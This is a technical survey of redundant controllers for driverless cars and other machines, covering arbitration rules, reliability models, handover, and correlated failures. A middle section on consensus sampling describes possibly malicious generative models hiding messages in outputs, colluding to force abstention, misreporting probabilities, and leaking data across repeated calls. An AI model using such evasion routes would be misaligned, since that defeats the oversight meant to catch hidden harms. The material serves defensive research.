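Another option is to feed every sensor into one large network and train it to combine them. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz argue against this with a small mathematical model in which two sensors give the right answer directly, with a small error rate ε, while the third gives it only as a product of three signals, which is harder to learn. Training a separate network for each sensor and taking the majority quickly reduces the error to the order of ε². A single network trained on all the sensors soon learns the two easy ones, but then stays at an error of ε for about 1/ε times as long as it would take to learn the hard sensor alone. If ε is 1 in 1,000, that is about 1,000 times as long. The model is deliberately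 simple, so it does not establish how large the effect is in a real car.

### The Safety Shell's preferences and limits

Every channel in the Safety Shell can fully drive the car and continue the journey. The arbiter starts from the matrix of results from testing every plan against every world model. It then calculates a last safe intervention time for each plan, which is how long the car could follow the plan before it would have to brake at full strength to avoid an unreasonable risk. If a plan has no such risk, its time is infinite.

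Each channel also has a preference, which the designers express in seconds so that the arbiter can compare it with the time left. In the simulations, the preferences were 1.8, 1.5 and 1.0 seconds for the first, second and third channels. Ten times a second, the arbiter applies three rules in order:

1. If at least 2 seconds have passed since the last switch, and a more preferred channel has a plan with at least 1.9 seconds left, switch to that channel.
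2. Otherwise, if the time left on the current plan has fallen to another channel's preference or below, switch to that channel, provided that its own plan has at least 1.9 seconds left. If several qualify, take the most preferred.
3. Otherwise, keep the current channel until its plan has 0.4 seconds left, then brake as hard as possible.

In the simulated scene with the misplaced pedestrian, the first channel's plan had 1.6 seconds left. That was more than the second channel's preference of 1.5 seconds, so the arbiter waited in case the first channel corrected itself. It did not, so the second channel took over a tenth of a second later, when 1.5 seconds were left. A third channel, with a preference of 1.0 seconds, would have had to wait half a second longer.

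The designers suggest setting the preferences by how hard each channel should have to brake after taking over. At speed v, with comfortable braking a and full braking A, the preference is

preference = (v ÷ 2) × (1/a − 1/A)

At 20 metres per second, with full braking at 8 m/s², a channel that should brake at no more than 3.5 m/s² needs about 1.6 seconds, or about 1.0 second if the limit is 4.5 m/s². The arbiter can also give a channel lower preference if its recent plans have often been unsafe, although the short simulations did not use this feature.

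The simulations compared the Safety Shell with several other designs. The simplest had one channel and no check. A second had a safety channel that could only make the car stop. A third let its planner use only space that both world models classified as free. A fourth had three world models but one planner, and replaced dangerous commands with braking or small steering changes set by fixed rules. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the car reached its destination in reasonable time when only the main channel had an error.

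| Error in the main channel | No check | Checker that stops the car | Shared free space | Three world models, fixed rules | Safety Shell (two or three channels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong prediction | 22 | 0 | Not tested | 100 | 100 |
| Missed object | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Misplaced object | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Dangerous plan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100 |

Every design with a check avoided all crashes in these runs, but the designs differed in what the car could do after a veto. A car with fixed rules and one planner could brake behind a pedestrian walking in its lane but could not plan a way around them. The Safety Shell could hand control to a channel that had already planned a way around.

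When the first two channels had the same error, the three-channel Safety Shell reached its destination in 94 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the error. The design with fixed rules, which also has a third world model, did so in either 50 or 100 per cent. The Safety Shell's third channel was much more useful than having none, although it could drive no faster than 50 kilometres an hour, which made the car too slow to finish in time in one test at 90.

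*The Safety Shell* also tested late detections, in which the first channel never detected an object and the second detected it 0.1 to 1.1 seconds before impact. The two-channel Safety Shell crashed less often than the checker that only stopped the car, because it could brake along whichever channel's path was least dangerous, including one that steered away from the object.

Part of the advantage comes from how the paper set up its baselines. The checker that stopped the car then switched off the main channel, so the car could never complete any journey in which the checker intervened. The paper acknowledges that both this design and the one with shared free space could let the car resume, although their original descriptions did not include this ability. The tests covered only ten scenarios on simple roads, and the paper warns against generalising from them to all driving.

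On a crowded street, each channel may detect some risk in every plan, leaving the car unable to move. If every option, including emergency braking, is dangerous, the arbiter brakes even when one channel has a less harmful plan. *The Safety Shell* leaves both problems to future work.

### Comparing four designs over years of driving

Drago and colleagues calculated how voting, Kopetz's design, the layered design and AD-EYE would each fare over 5,000 to 35,000 hours of motorway operation. In their model, the car is either working, safely stopped or unsafe. The model doesn't include repairs, so a car that leaves the working state never returns to it.

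The results depend on assumed failure rates. Each complex part, such as a planner or monitor, fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, or once in 100,000 hours on average. Each simple part, such as a voter, fails at 10⁻⁶ per hour. In the baseline, 87.5 per cent of the complex parts' failures are independent and the rest have a common cause. A failed complex part produces wrong outputs 30 per cent of the time and otherwise goes silent. A stored stop succeeds 85 per cent of the time.

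The three voting channels run different software, so they can disagree even when all of them work. Analyzing voting therefore requires one more assumption, the rate of these disagreements. Drago and colleagues tried 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ per hour. In their model, one such disagreement leaves the voter without a majority, triggers the stored stop and ends the mission.

| Design | Safety over the mission | Time in operation | Chance of a safe ending in the long run |
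|---|---|---|---|
| Layered checking | Highest | Fairly long | Among the lowest |
| Kopetz's design | High and steady | Short | Second highest |
| AD-EYE | Middling | Fairly short | Highest |
| Voting, disagreement at 10⁻⁶ | High at first, later below Kopetz's | Among the longest | Among the lowest |
| Voting, disagreement at 10⁻⁵ | Second lowest | Among the longest | Low |
| Voting, disagreement at 10⁻⁴ | Lowest | Shortest | Higher than with rarer disagreement |

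Frequent disagreement makes voting unsafe because each disagreement triggers a stored stop, and some stops fail. At 10⁻⁴ disagreements per hour, with 15 per cent of the stops failing, disagreement alone makes the car unsafe at a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which exceeds the assumed failure rate of an entire channel. The stops also end missions early, so this version has the lowest reliability, which is the chance of still being in operation at a given time.

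When disagreement is rarer, voting has the highest reliability because it can continue after losing a channel. Layered checking can also continue after losing its fallback layer. Both designs then drive with less protection, and their safety falls over time. In voting, two broken channels may agree on a dangerous output, or the last remaining channel may be wrong. Kopetz's design stops at the first failure, so it spends little time driving with less protection.

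The long-run ranking differs because it does not account for how long the car lasts. Without repairs, every car eventually stops or becomes unsafe, and the long-run figure is the share that stop safely. In an invented example, one design ends its mission at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, and 15 per cent of the endings are unsafe. A second design ends its mission at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and 30 per cent are unsafe.

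| Time | First design: unsafe endings so far | Second design: unsafe endings so far |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 hours | 5.9% | 1.5% |
| 35,000 hours | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| No time limit | 15% | 30% |

The second design is safer throughout the first 35,000 hours but less safe in the long run. Layered checking resembles the second design because a car using it can keep driving after losing its fallback layer, and later failures can then make the car unsafe. For a car that its owner services and eventually replaces, the results over the mission matter more than the long-run share.

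Drago and colleagues varied their assumptions to see which ones mattered. Changing the share of independent failures altered how soon the missions ended but hardly changed how they ended. Varying the success rate of the stored stop between 75 and 95 per cent affected AD-EYE and Kopetz's design most, because they use it more often.

When more failures produced wrong outputs instead of silence, missions became shorter in the voting designs but longer in AD-EYE and Kopetz's design. A longer mission does not always mean a safer car, because a silent monitor stops the car at once, while one that gives wrong verdicts may let it continue for a time. In AD-EYE, a fallback that has started to produce wrong plans can also go unnoticed, because nothing checks it.

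All the rates are assumptions based on preliminary estimates and on guidelines agreed with the industry working group, not measurements from real cars. Drago and colleagues present their numbers as indicative. Giving the same failure rate to a planner, a monitor and a simplified fallback makes the designs easier to compare, but a simpler fallback might fail less often. Two of the five authors work for TTTech Auto, which develops safety systems for cars.

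The assumed disagreement rates are probably too low for independently trained planners. Even the highest, 10⁻⁴ per hour, means one disagreement in 10,000 hours of driving. Two planners might differ on which side to pass an obstacle many times a day, and a voter that ended the journey at every disagreement would be useless. The model also treats failures as random and permanent, whereas a functional insufficiency may appear in one scene and disappear in the next.

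### Handing over from one controller to another

A plan is safe only from the state it starts in. Suppose A plans to pass the obstacle at −2 metres and B at +2, and the arbiter chooses A. A second later, the car is at −1.2 metres and still moving left, whereas B's original plan would have put it at about +1.2. If the arbiter switched to B's original plan now, the car would swing back across the front of the obstacle.

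B therefore has to keep replanning from the state A's actions produce. From −1.2 metres, passing on the left may be the only safe option, so B should propose it too, even though it first proposed passing on the right. At 20 metres per second, a car travels 4 metres during 0.2 seconds of planning, so each controller should plan from where the chosen action will have taken the car by the time the plan is ready.

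Controllers with memory have a further problem, because the one in reserve can keep reacting to errors that it has no power to correct. Suppose a speed controller calculates its acceleration as

acceleration = 0.5 × error + 0.1 × running total of the error

A reserve controller may have a target speed of 20 metres per second while the active controller holds the car at 19. The error is 1, and after 60 seconds the reserve controller's running total of the error is 60. If it took over then, it would command 6.5 m/s², close to the hardest acceleration a sports car can manage. Engineers can prevent this by continually resetting the total so that the reserve controller's command matches the one the car is carrying out. A neural network with memory likewise needs to receive the actions the car took, not the ones the network proposed.

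A handover can cause a danger that a single controller would have avoided. In *PADRE*, Essamé, Arlat and Powell describe driverless trains that may proceed only as far as a controller allows. The controller for one section of track has a primary unit and a backup. A train enters, and the primary registers it and lets it proceed, but a transmission error keeps the message from reaching the backup. The primary then fails. The backup takes over with no record of the train, so it lets the next train advance along track that seems empty. A single controller that missed the first train would not have let it into the section.

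Their remedy keeps an outdated backup from taking over. The primary forwards every incoming message to the backup and waits for confirmation before acting on it. It also regularly sends the backup permission to stay on standby. If a confirmation does not arrive, the primary stops sending these permissions and waits until the last one must have expired. By then the backup has quarantined itself and can neither send commands nor take over until it has copied the primary's current state. A relay prevents both units from being in charge at once.

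The wait Q must satisfy

Q ≥ Δ(1 + ρ) + I(1 + 2ρ)

Here, Δ is the longest delay that the backup accepts for a message, I is how long each permission lasts, and ρ is the largest error in the clocks' speed. If Δ is 0.1 seconds, I is 0.5 seconds and the clocks are accurate, the wait is just over 0.6 seconds.

Trains can tolerate such a wait because they can safely stop at any time. A car at 20 metres per second would travel 12 metres in 0.6 seconds. Unlike the units in *PADRE*, two differently trained networks cannot copy each other's internal memory, but they can exchange facts that both can use, such as which plan the car is following and which vehicles have to give way. A peer that lacks this information should not be eligible to take over.

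### When switching itself is the danger

Frequent switching between controllers can make a machine unstable even if each controller would be stable on its own. In an invented example, the car has position error x and heading error y, in convenient units. At each step, controller A turns the errors (x, y) into (0, 2x), and controller B turns them into (2y, 0). Either controller alone brings both errors to zero within two steps, but alternating between them, starting with A, quadruples the position error every two steps.

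| Step | A alone | B alone | A and B in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (4, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 8) |
| 4 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (16, 0) |

Either controller alone removes all errors within two steps. But when they alternate, the errors double at every step, because each controller increases the error that the other is about to amplify. Checking each controller separately would not reveal the problem.

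The usual protection against frequent switching is a minimum time between switches, which gives each controller a chance to settle the machine. *The Safety Shell* requires a 2-second wait before a switch based only on preference. It notes that frequent switching also makes the ride uncomfortable and the car harder for other road users to predict. Switches made for safety are exempt, because a car should not keep following a dangerous plan until a timer runs out.

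For these exempt switches, the Safety Shell relies on a gap between its thresholds. A plan counts as safe if it has at least 1.9 seconds left, but the system makes a safety switch away from it only when that time falls to another channel's preference value, which is at most 1.8 seconds. The system therefore never makes safety switches between two plans that both remain safe. However, the gap is narrow. If a phantom object keeps appearing and disappearing in one world model, the time left on a plan can jump between infinity and less than 1.5 seconds, and two channels affected in turn could pass control back and forth within a second.

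## Consensus among models that produce random outputs

Many generative models choose their outputs at random. A language model may write two different replies to the same request because it picks each token (a word or piece of a word) according to probabilities it calculates. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens gives the probability of the whole reply. Such a model can therefore produce its own output and also calculate how likely it was to produce another model's output.

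*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) uses the probabilities that models assign to outputs to combine several models when some may be unsafe. Its method, consensus sampling, favours outputs that several of the models could plausibly have produced. If it finds none, it abstains and returns nothing.

The method is for harms that nobody can find by inspecting an output, such as a hidden message in a picture (steganography) or a deliberate security hole in a long program. Kalai (2025), in a talk also called *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, points out that a model can calculate how likely it was to produce an exact picture of a cat, whereas a person who drew the picture could not. If one model gives the picture a far higher probability than the other models do, the picture is suspect even though it looks ordinary.

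The idea came from work on copyright. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, 2023) train two models on separate halves of a data set, so that each copyrighted work appears in only one half. They combine the models by giving each output a probability proportional to the smaller of the two models' probabilities. In their example, each model reproduces its own memorised work half the time, and the two otherwise behave identically. Neither model ever produces the other's memorised work, so the combined model never produces either work.

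### The algorithm

Consensus sampling takes k models and two settings. The number s says how many of the models the designer assumes to be safe, without having to know which ones, and R is the maximum number of rounds. Each round works as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and let it produce an output y.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to y.
3. Return y with a probability equal to the acceptance ratio below. Otherwise, start another round.

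acceptance ratio = (average of the s smallest probabilities) ÷ (average of all k probabilities)

If R rounds pass without a result, the algorithm abstains. The ratio is 1 when all the models are equally likely to produce y, and 0 when at least s of them would never produce it. A smaller s makes the test stricter. If s equals k, the ratio is always 1, so the algorithm returns the output of a randomly chosen model.

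Suppose there are three models and three possible outputs. Outputs a and b are safe and u is unsafe. The third model is unsafe, and s is 2.

| | a | b | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Average of all three | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Average of the two smallest | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Acceptance ratio | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

A plain mixture, which picks a model at random and returns its output, produces u 27 per cent of the time. Consensus sampling never produces u, because two of the three models assign it zero probability.

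The chance that a given round returns a particular output is the chance of drawing it times its acceptance ratio. The average over all k models cancels, which leaves the average of the s smallest probabilities. Adding these up over all outputs gives Z, the chance that a round returns anything:

Z = 0.30 + 0.25 + 0 = 0.55

probability of abstaining = (1 − Z)^R

The chance that the algorithm returns neither *a* nor *b* after three rounds is 0.45³, or about 9 per cent. It returns *a* about 50 per cent of the time and *b* about 41 per cent.

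If Model 3, the unsafe model, put all its probability on u, Z would fall to 0.45 and the algorithm would abstain about 17 per cent of the time. Kalai and colleagues prove that Model 3 cannot raise the abstention rate any further. The overlap of the two safe models is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities, which here is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. Z cannot fall below half of this overlap. The general result requires a majority of the models to be safe.

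### The guarantee and its proof

Let U be the set of unsafe outputs, and let a model's risk be its probability of producing something in U. Kalai and colleagues prove that

risk of consensus sampling ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models)

The proof uses g(y), the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models give to y. Each round returns y with probability at most g(y), so R rounds return it with probability at most R × g(y). Summing these bounds over every y in U gives a total risk of at most R times the sum of g(y).

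For any output, the average of the s smallest probabilities is at most the average probability that the s lowest-risk models assign to it. The sum of g(y) over U is therefore at most the sum of these models' average probabilities over U, which is their average risk.

The bound holds for every definition of "unsafe" at once, because the argument doesn't depend on what U contains. Extra rounds eventually stop adding to the risk, because the factor never exceeds 1/Z, which is about 1.8 in the example. Kalai and colleagues also prove that no other rule can improve on this trade-off, since any rule that abstains less often has a larger factor in the worst case.

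The bound is a multiple of the underlying risk, so it may be useless when that risk is moderate, though it stays low when the risk is small. Kalai gives the example of a model that a user can trick into harmful behaviour about 5 per cent of the time. With a factor of 10, the bound is 50 per cent. If a safe model would plant a security hole only once in a billion programs, the same factor gives a bound of one in 100 million.

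### "Could have produced this" and "judges this safe"

Suppose instead that Model 1 always produces a, Model 2 always produces b, and Model 3 always produces u. Each output then has a probability of 1 under one model and 0 under the other two. With s at 2, the average of the two smallest probabilities is 0 for every output, so Z is 0 and the algorithm always abstains, however many rounds it runs, even though a and b are both safe.

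Suppose two controllers always pass an obstacle on opposite sides. Each gives the other's choice a probability of zero, even though each could calculate that the other's path misses the obstacle. An acceptance test checks an action's consequences rather than whether the action fits a peer's habits.

The difference also matters when the other controllers are likely to do something dangerous. In the earlier scene, where only controller C has detected a pedestrian, suppose A and B each drive on 99 per cent of the time and C stops 99 per cent of the time. With s at 2, the two smallest probabilities average 0.5 for driving on and 0.01 for stopping, so when consensus sampling returns an action, it is to drive on 98 per cent of the time. This doesn't break the guarantee, because only one of the three controllers is safe here. But if any controller could veto an action, C alone would have blocked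 this one.

An acceptance test is better when a checker can calculate the harm from the action, as with a collision, and when good controllers may choose very different actions. The probability test is better when a checker cannot detect the harm by inspecting the output, safe models almost never cause that harm, and those models often produce the same outputs.

The probability test also rejects good outputs that only one model would have found. Kalai and colleagues accept this drawback because a lone "genius" could be the malicious model. They cite Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the US standards institute NIST approved. It seemed the best-designed option, but turned out to contain a back door planted by the National Security Agency.

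To combine the tests, Kalai and colleagues suggest letting a small, trusted model write the output with short hints from larger models, which then judge whether the result is valid. This method uses the larger models' abilities but relies on the small model to keep the outputs within a range that several systems could share.

The probability test does not work for every robot controller. *FocusVLA* (2026) divides robot models that take images and instructions into autoregressive ones and ones based on diffusion or flow matching, which turn random noise into an action. The controller in *TBD-VLA* (2026) suits the test because it writes movements as tokens from a fixed vocabulary and calculates the probability of a sequence block by block. Vyas and colleagues explain that a diffusion model's probability for one image is a sum over all the paths of noise that end in that image, which is hard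 to compute. According to *FocusVLA*, many recent autoregressive controllers also predict continuous movements directly instead of choosing tokens.

### Tests on bit strings and images

Kalai and colleagues ran two small experiments, both with three sources and s = 2. In the first, each output was a string of 64 bits. One safe source generated each bit as 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the other generated a 1 with probability 0.52. The unsafe source also generated 0 and 1 with equal probability, except at secret positions where it wrote a message of 1 to 16 bits. An output counted as unsafe if those positions contained the message.

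Over 20,000 trials per setting, consensus sampling suppressed longer messages more strongly, and extra rounds reduced abstention. The fair coin matches a one-bit message half the time by chance, so the method has little to suppress. It matches a 16-bit message only once in about 65,000 strings, so an output that contains the message stands out.

The second experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, an openly available model that builds images from tokens. Two of the three sources generated ordinary images for 30 prompts, such as a lighthouse in a storm. The third source hid a made-up 20-digit card number in each image. These images also looked ordinary, but a decoder recovered the number from all 150. A plain mixture of the three sources would return such an image a third of the time.

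| Rounds | Abstained (%) | Abstention predicted by the formula (%) | Returned a hidden number (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | 23 | 25 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 13 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The prediction assumes Z is 0.5 because the two ordinary sources match exactly and the third almost never produces the same image. The measured rates are consistent with the prediction, but a sample of 30 prompts is too small to rule out a true rate of hidden numbers as high as 12 per cent.

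The experiment was also an easy test. Both safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped perfectly, and the unsafe source gave its own images a probability of 1, which made them easy to spot. Kalai and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check. It does not show how often separately trained image models would agree.

### Where the method stops working

**Good models may overlap very little.** Vyas and colleagues trained two language models on separate parts of the same data set. For the larger pair, requiring agreement caused an average loss of 0.23 bits per token, or an overlap of about 85 per cent. If these overlaps multiplied from token to token, a 100-token reply would have an overlap of about one in 7 million, and consensus sampling would almost always abstain.

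That estimate is pessimistic, because a good model adapts to the text so far. For example, Kalai and colleagues note that a model may continue the punctuation style of the first half of a reply even if it would have started differently. They still regard low overlap as a central limitation. One remedy is to multiply the acceptance ratio by 2^L and cap the result at 1. This makes abstention much rarer but also multiplies the risk bound by 2^L, so setting L to 10 raises the bound about a thousandfold.

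Consensus is easier to reach on short answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compared only the final answers of language models from different developers. The answer that most of them agreed on was right for 72.6 per cent of olympiad mathematics problems, compared with 65.4 per cent for the majority answer from one model's repeated attempts. Counting matching answers does not guarantee protection against a malicious model, but the result shows that separately trained models can often reach the same short answer through different reasoning.

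**Leaks can add up over repeated calls.** In a single call, the unsafe models have no more influence than an adversary who sees R candidates from the safe models and can pick one or none. This choice among R + 1 options can carry at most log₂(R + 1) bits of hidden information. With three rounds (R = 3), the limit is 2 bits per call, so after 34 calls the bound no longer rules out a leak of the whole 67-bit card number.

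*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that, however strictly the related copyright guarantee limits each request, some model meets the limit and still lets a user reconstruct its entire training data with enough requests. Cohen built this model for the proof, so the result does not mean that ordinary models leak this way.

The risk bound also applies to each call separately, so small accidental risks add up over repeated calls, as they do for a veto that accepts a slight chance of failure at each decision.

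**The probabilities must be true.** The proof assumes that the algorithm can find out each model's true probability of producing an output. Suppose Model 3 always produces u but reports a probability of only one in a million, and the safe models correctly report the same figure for themselves. The acceptance ratio is then 1, so the algorithm accepts u whenever it picks Model 3. The machine therefore has to calculate the probabilities itself from each model's internal workings.

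**Consensus can miss faults that all the models share.** If every model is likely to produce the same unsafe output, the bound is high and the algorithm may return that output, even if no model is malicious. In Liu's tests, all the models in a panel gave the same wrong answer to 0.4 per cent of the questions in one mathematics test, 3 per cent in a graduate science test, and 14 per cent in a test with ten answer options, where wrong answers are more likely to match.

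*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Choosing models whose outputs overlap more may therefore mean choosing models that share more faults, and their agreement alone would not reveal those faults. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that measuring shared error usually requires knowing the right answers, which are missing where oversight matters most.

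### Reliable Consensus Sampling

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, a version of consensus sampling that never abstains. The paper argues that a system for tasks such as medical diagnosis or programming has to give an answer. Unsafe models can also collude to force abstention by giving safe outputs almost no probability.

The new version runs the same R rounds but keeps a list of the rejected outputs. If every round fails, it begins a "trace phase":

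1. Take the outputs with the highest acceptance ratios, up to s of them.
2. For each one, add up the n − s largest probabilities that the models give it, where n is the number of models.
3. Return the output with the largest total.

The risk bound gains a second term:

risk ≤ R × (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ

Here ρ is the chance that the trace phase returns something unsafe. The paper treats this term as negligible because (1 − Z)^R shrinks as R grows. But (1 − Z)^R is small only when R is large compared with 1/Z, and the paper caps R at the number of models. If Z is 0.001 and R is 5, the algorithm enters the trace phase 99.5 per cent of the time.

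In the earlier example with outputs a, b and u, the trace phase begins about 9 per cent of the time. With n = 3 and s = 2, its last step uses only the largest probability for each output, which is 0.6 for a, 0.5 for b and 0.8 for u, so it returns u whenever u is one of the two outputs it compares. If the list keeps repeated outputs as separate entries, this requires at least two of the three rejected outputs to be u, which happens in about 64 per cent of trace phases. The new version therefore emits u about 6 per cent of the time, while consensus sampling never does. When each model always gives a different output, all candidates tie, and the new version returns u a third of the time if ties are broken at random. The paper's proof excludes this case by assuming Z is above zero.

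The paper's experiments built the safe models' probabilities from real language models and simulated the unsafe models by distorting those probabilities. The "safe rate" is the percentage of runs that returned an output from a safe model, regardless of the output's content. The last column is 100 minus the safe rate and the abstention rate.

| Situation | Method | Safe rate (%) | Abstained (%) | Output from an unsafe model (%) |
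|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half unsafe | Consensus sampling | 20.4 | 71.8 | 7.8 |
| | Reliable version | 82.9 | 0 | 17.1 |
| Half unsafe | Consensus sampling | 15.8 | 72.5 | 11.7 |
| | Reliable version | 81.5 | 0 | 18.5 |
| Unsafe models collude | Consensus sampling | 1.5 | 83.0 | 15.6 |
| | Reliable version | 67.9 | 0 | 32.1 |

Most of the increase in safe rates, which the paper presents as a fivefold gain in safety, comes from answering where consensus sampling abstained. The new version returned outputs from unsafe models more often in every situation, and about twice as often under collusion. But a larger share of the outputs it returned came from safe models, so it is the better choice if the system must always answer. A machine with a safe fallback can switch to it when the algorithm abstains, which makes the extra risk harder to justify.

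The paper also describes variants. One flips a coin after R failed rounds to decide whether to abstain or begin the trace phase. Another learns from outputs that later prove unsafe. When a similar request arrives, it drops the model that gave the unsafe output the highest probability. This variant identified unsafe models with about 90 per cent accuracy in the simulations. A third, for models that do not reveal their probabilities, asks each model to score how strongly it supports an output. This brings the method closer to an acceptance test, but the proof no longer applies, because a model's score need not match how often it would produce the output.

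## How to keep the controllers from failing together

Voting, vetoes and fallbacks all rely on one controller being right when another goes wrong. Their value depends on how often controllers fail together, and the controllers' separate failure rates are not enough to calculate that.

Suppose two controllers each fail on one demand in 1,000, where a demand is an occasion that calls for the right action, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is

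0.001 × 0.001 = 1 in a million

Now suppose that 5 per cent of each controller's failures have a cause that also makes the other fail, such as low sun shining into both cameras. These shared failures occur on 0.05 × 0.001 of demands, or 50 in a million. The remaining failures coincide by chance on about 0.9 demands in a million. Both controllers therefore fail on about 51 demands in a million, about 50 times as often as before.

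Improving each controller separately hardly changes this figure. If engineers made the unshared failures ten times rarer, the total would fall only from 50.9 to 50.0 in a million. Adding a third controller would still leave the total at about 50 in a million if the low sun blinded that one too.

Failures can also coincide when the controllers have no parts in common, because some scenes are hard for everyone. Suppose 1 per cent of scenes are hard, and each controller fails in a tenth of those and never elsewhere. Each still fails once in 1,000 scenes. Even if chance alone decides which hard scenes defeat which controller, both fail in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all scenes, or 100 in a million. In general, if θ is the chance that a controller fails in a given scene, and p is its average over all scenes, then

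chance that both fail = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ

Eckhardt and Lee published this analysis in 1985 for programs written by separate teams. It assumes that the same scenes are hard for both controllers. If glare makes one fail and spray makes the other fail, they may fail together no more often than if their failures were independent, or even less often.

### How two frozen sensors outvoted a working one

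On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 on XL Airways Germany flight 888T crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. The aircraft had three sensors for its angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wings. An aircraft stalls if this angle grows too large, so the flight computers use the readings to stop the nose from rising too far.

According to the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, ground staff had rinsed the aircraft days earlier without covering the sensors, and water got into two of them. The water froze in flight, and both sensors stuck at almost the same angle. The computers used the two readings that agreed and rejected the third, which came from the only working sensor. The crew then slowed the aircraft to check its stall protection, which could not respond because the stuck sensors still showed a normal angle. The BEA also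 criticised the crew for improvising this check at low altitude.

A majority vote works when faulty parts give different outputs, but here a single rinse had given two of the three sensors the same fault. Checking the readings against other information, such as airspeed, might have exposed the fault, because in level flight the angle of attack has to increase as an aircraft slows down, and two of the readings did not change.

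### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students could not discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

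Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 7 in 10,000 tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 126 would be expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the students had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer when the computer rounds the numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, remembered that the angle between them can be 0 degrees but forgot that it can also be 180. Working at different universities did not prevent this, since programs from both failed on the same tests.

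The result provoked a long dispute with Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a pioneer of N-version programming, and his former students. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). The critics argued that the experiment's student programmers had followed no strict development process, that the problem was too small to allow much diversity, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They also said that UCLA's experiments had found very few identical faults.

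Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. Counting identical faults does not test independence, because two different faults can make programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson also cited a NASA-led experiment, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, in which 20 programs from four universities again did not fail independently. The critics had offered no data showing that a stricter process would make programs fail independently.

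Another objection, which matters more for machines with a fallback, is that Knight and Leveson counted a system as having failed whenever most of its programs failed, even if their wrong answers differed. A voter that receives three different answers can detect that something is wrong, and a car could then use its fallback.

Redundancy still made failures some 17 times rarer. Groups of three programs failed on about 40 tests in a million, compared with 700 for an average single program. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed on about one test in a million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate about fortyfold.

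Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have again begun to experiment with writing many versions of a program, because language models can do it cheaply. Versions written by one model may well share more misconceptions than those written by students 3,000 miles apart did.

### Separately trained networks make the same mistakes

Learned models show the same pattern. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test...*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained pairs of neural networks to recognise handwritten letters or small photographs. They measured the correlation between the two networks' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide.

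| What differed between the two networks | Correlation, letters | Correlation, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Only the chance element in training | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Architecture and method of setting initial values | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Training data | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| All of these | 0.58 | 0.65 |

In the most diverse pair of networks for letters, each network got about 10 per cent of the images wrong. Their errors had a correlation of 0.58, so both networks were wrong on about 6.5 per cent of the images, compared with 1.1 per cent if their errors had been independent.

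The correlation between the networks' errors was close to 1 on the images where they were most confident and about 0.25 on the least certain eighth. Some of the confident errors may come from mislabelled images, which would count against both networks. Even so, a controller should not treat its peer's confidence as extra evidence when both have reached the same conclusion.

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, studied a task closer to driving. They collected 2,000 images per camera from a simulated car and ran several published object detectors on them. They counted an error when a detector missed an object or reported one that was not there. A single detector was wrong on 19.4 per cent of objects. No voting rule can correct an error that every detector makes, but such errors fell to 9.6 per cent of objects with two different detectors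 and to 4.4 per cent with five.

Part of this fall comes from the counting method, because an object that one detector falsely reports is added to the total as one the other detectors got right. The figures are still useful for comparing pairs. The last column below multiplies the two error rates, assuming they are equal, which gives the largest value possible if the errors were independent.

| Pair of detectors | Both wrong (%) | Most that independence would allow (%) |
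|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n (same family) | 15.6 | 4.1 |
| YOLOv8n and SSD | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| YOLOv8n and FCOS | 7.8 | 3.0 |
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1 | 3.9 |

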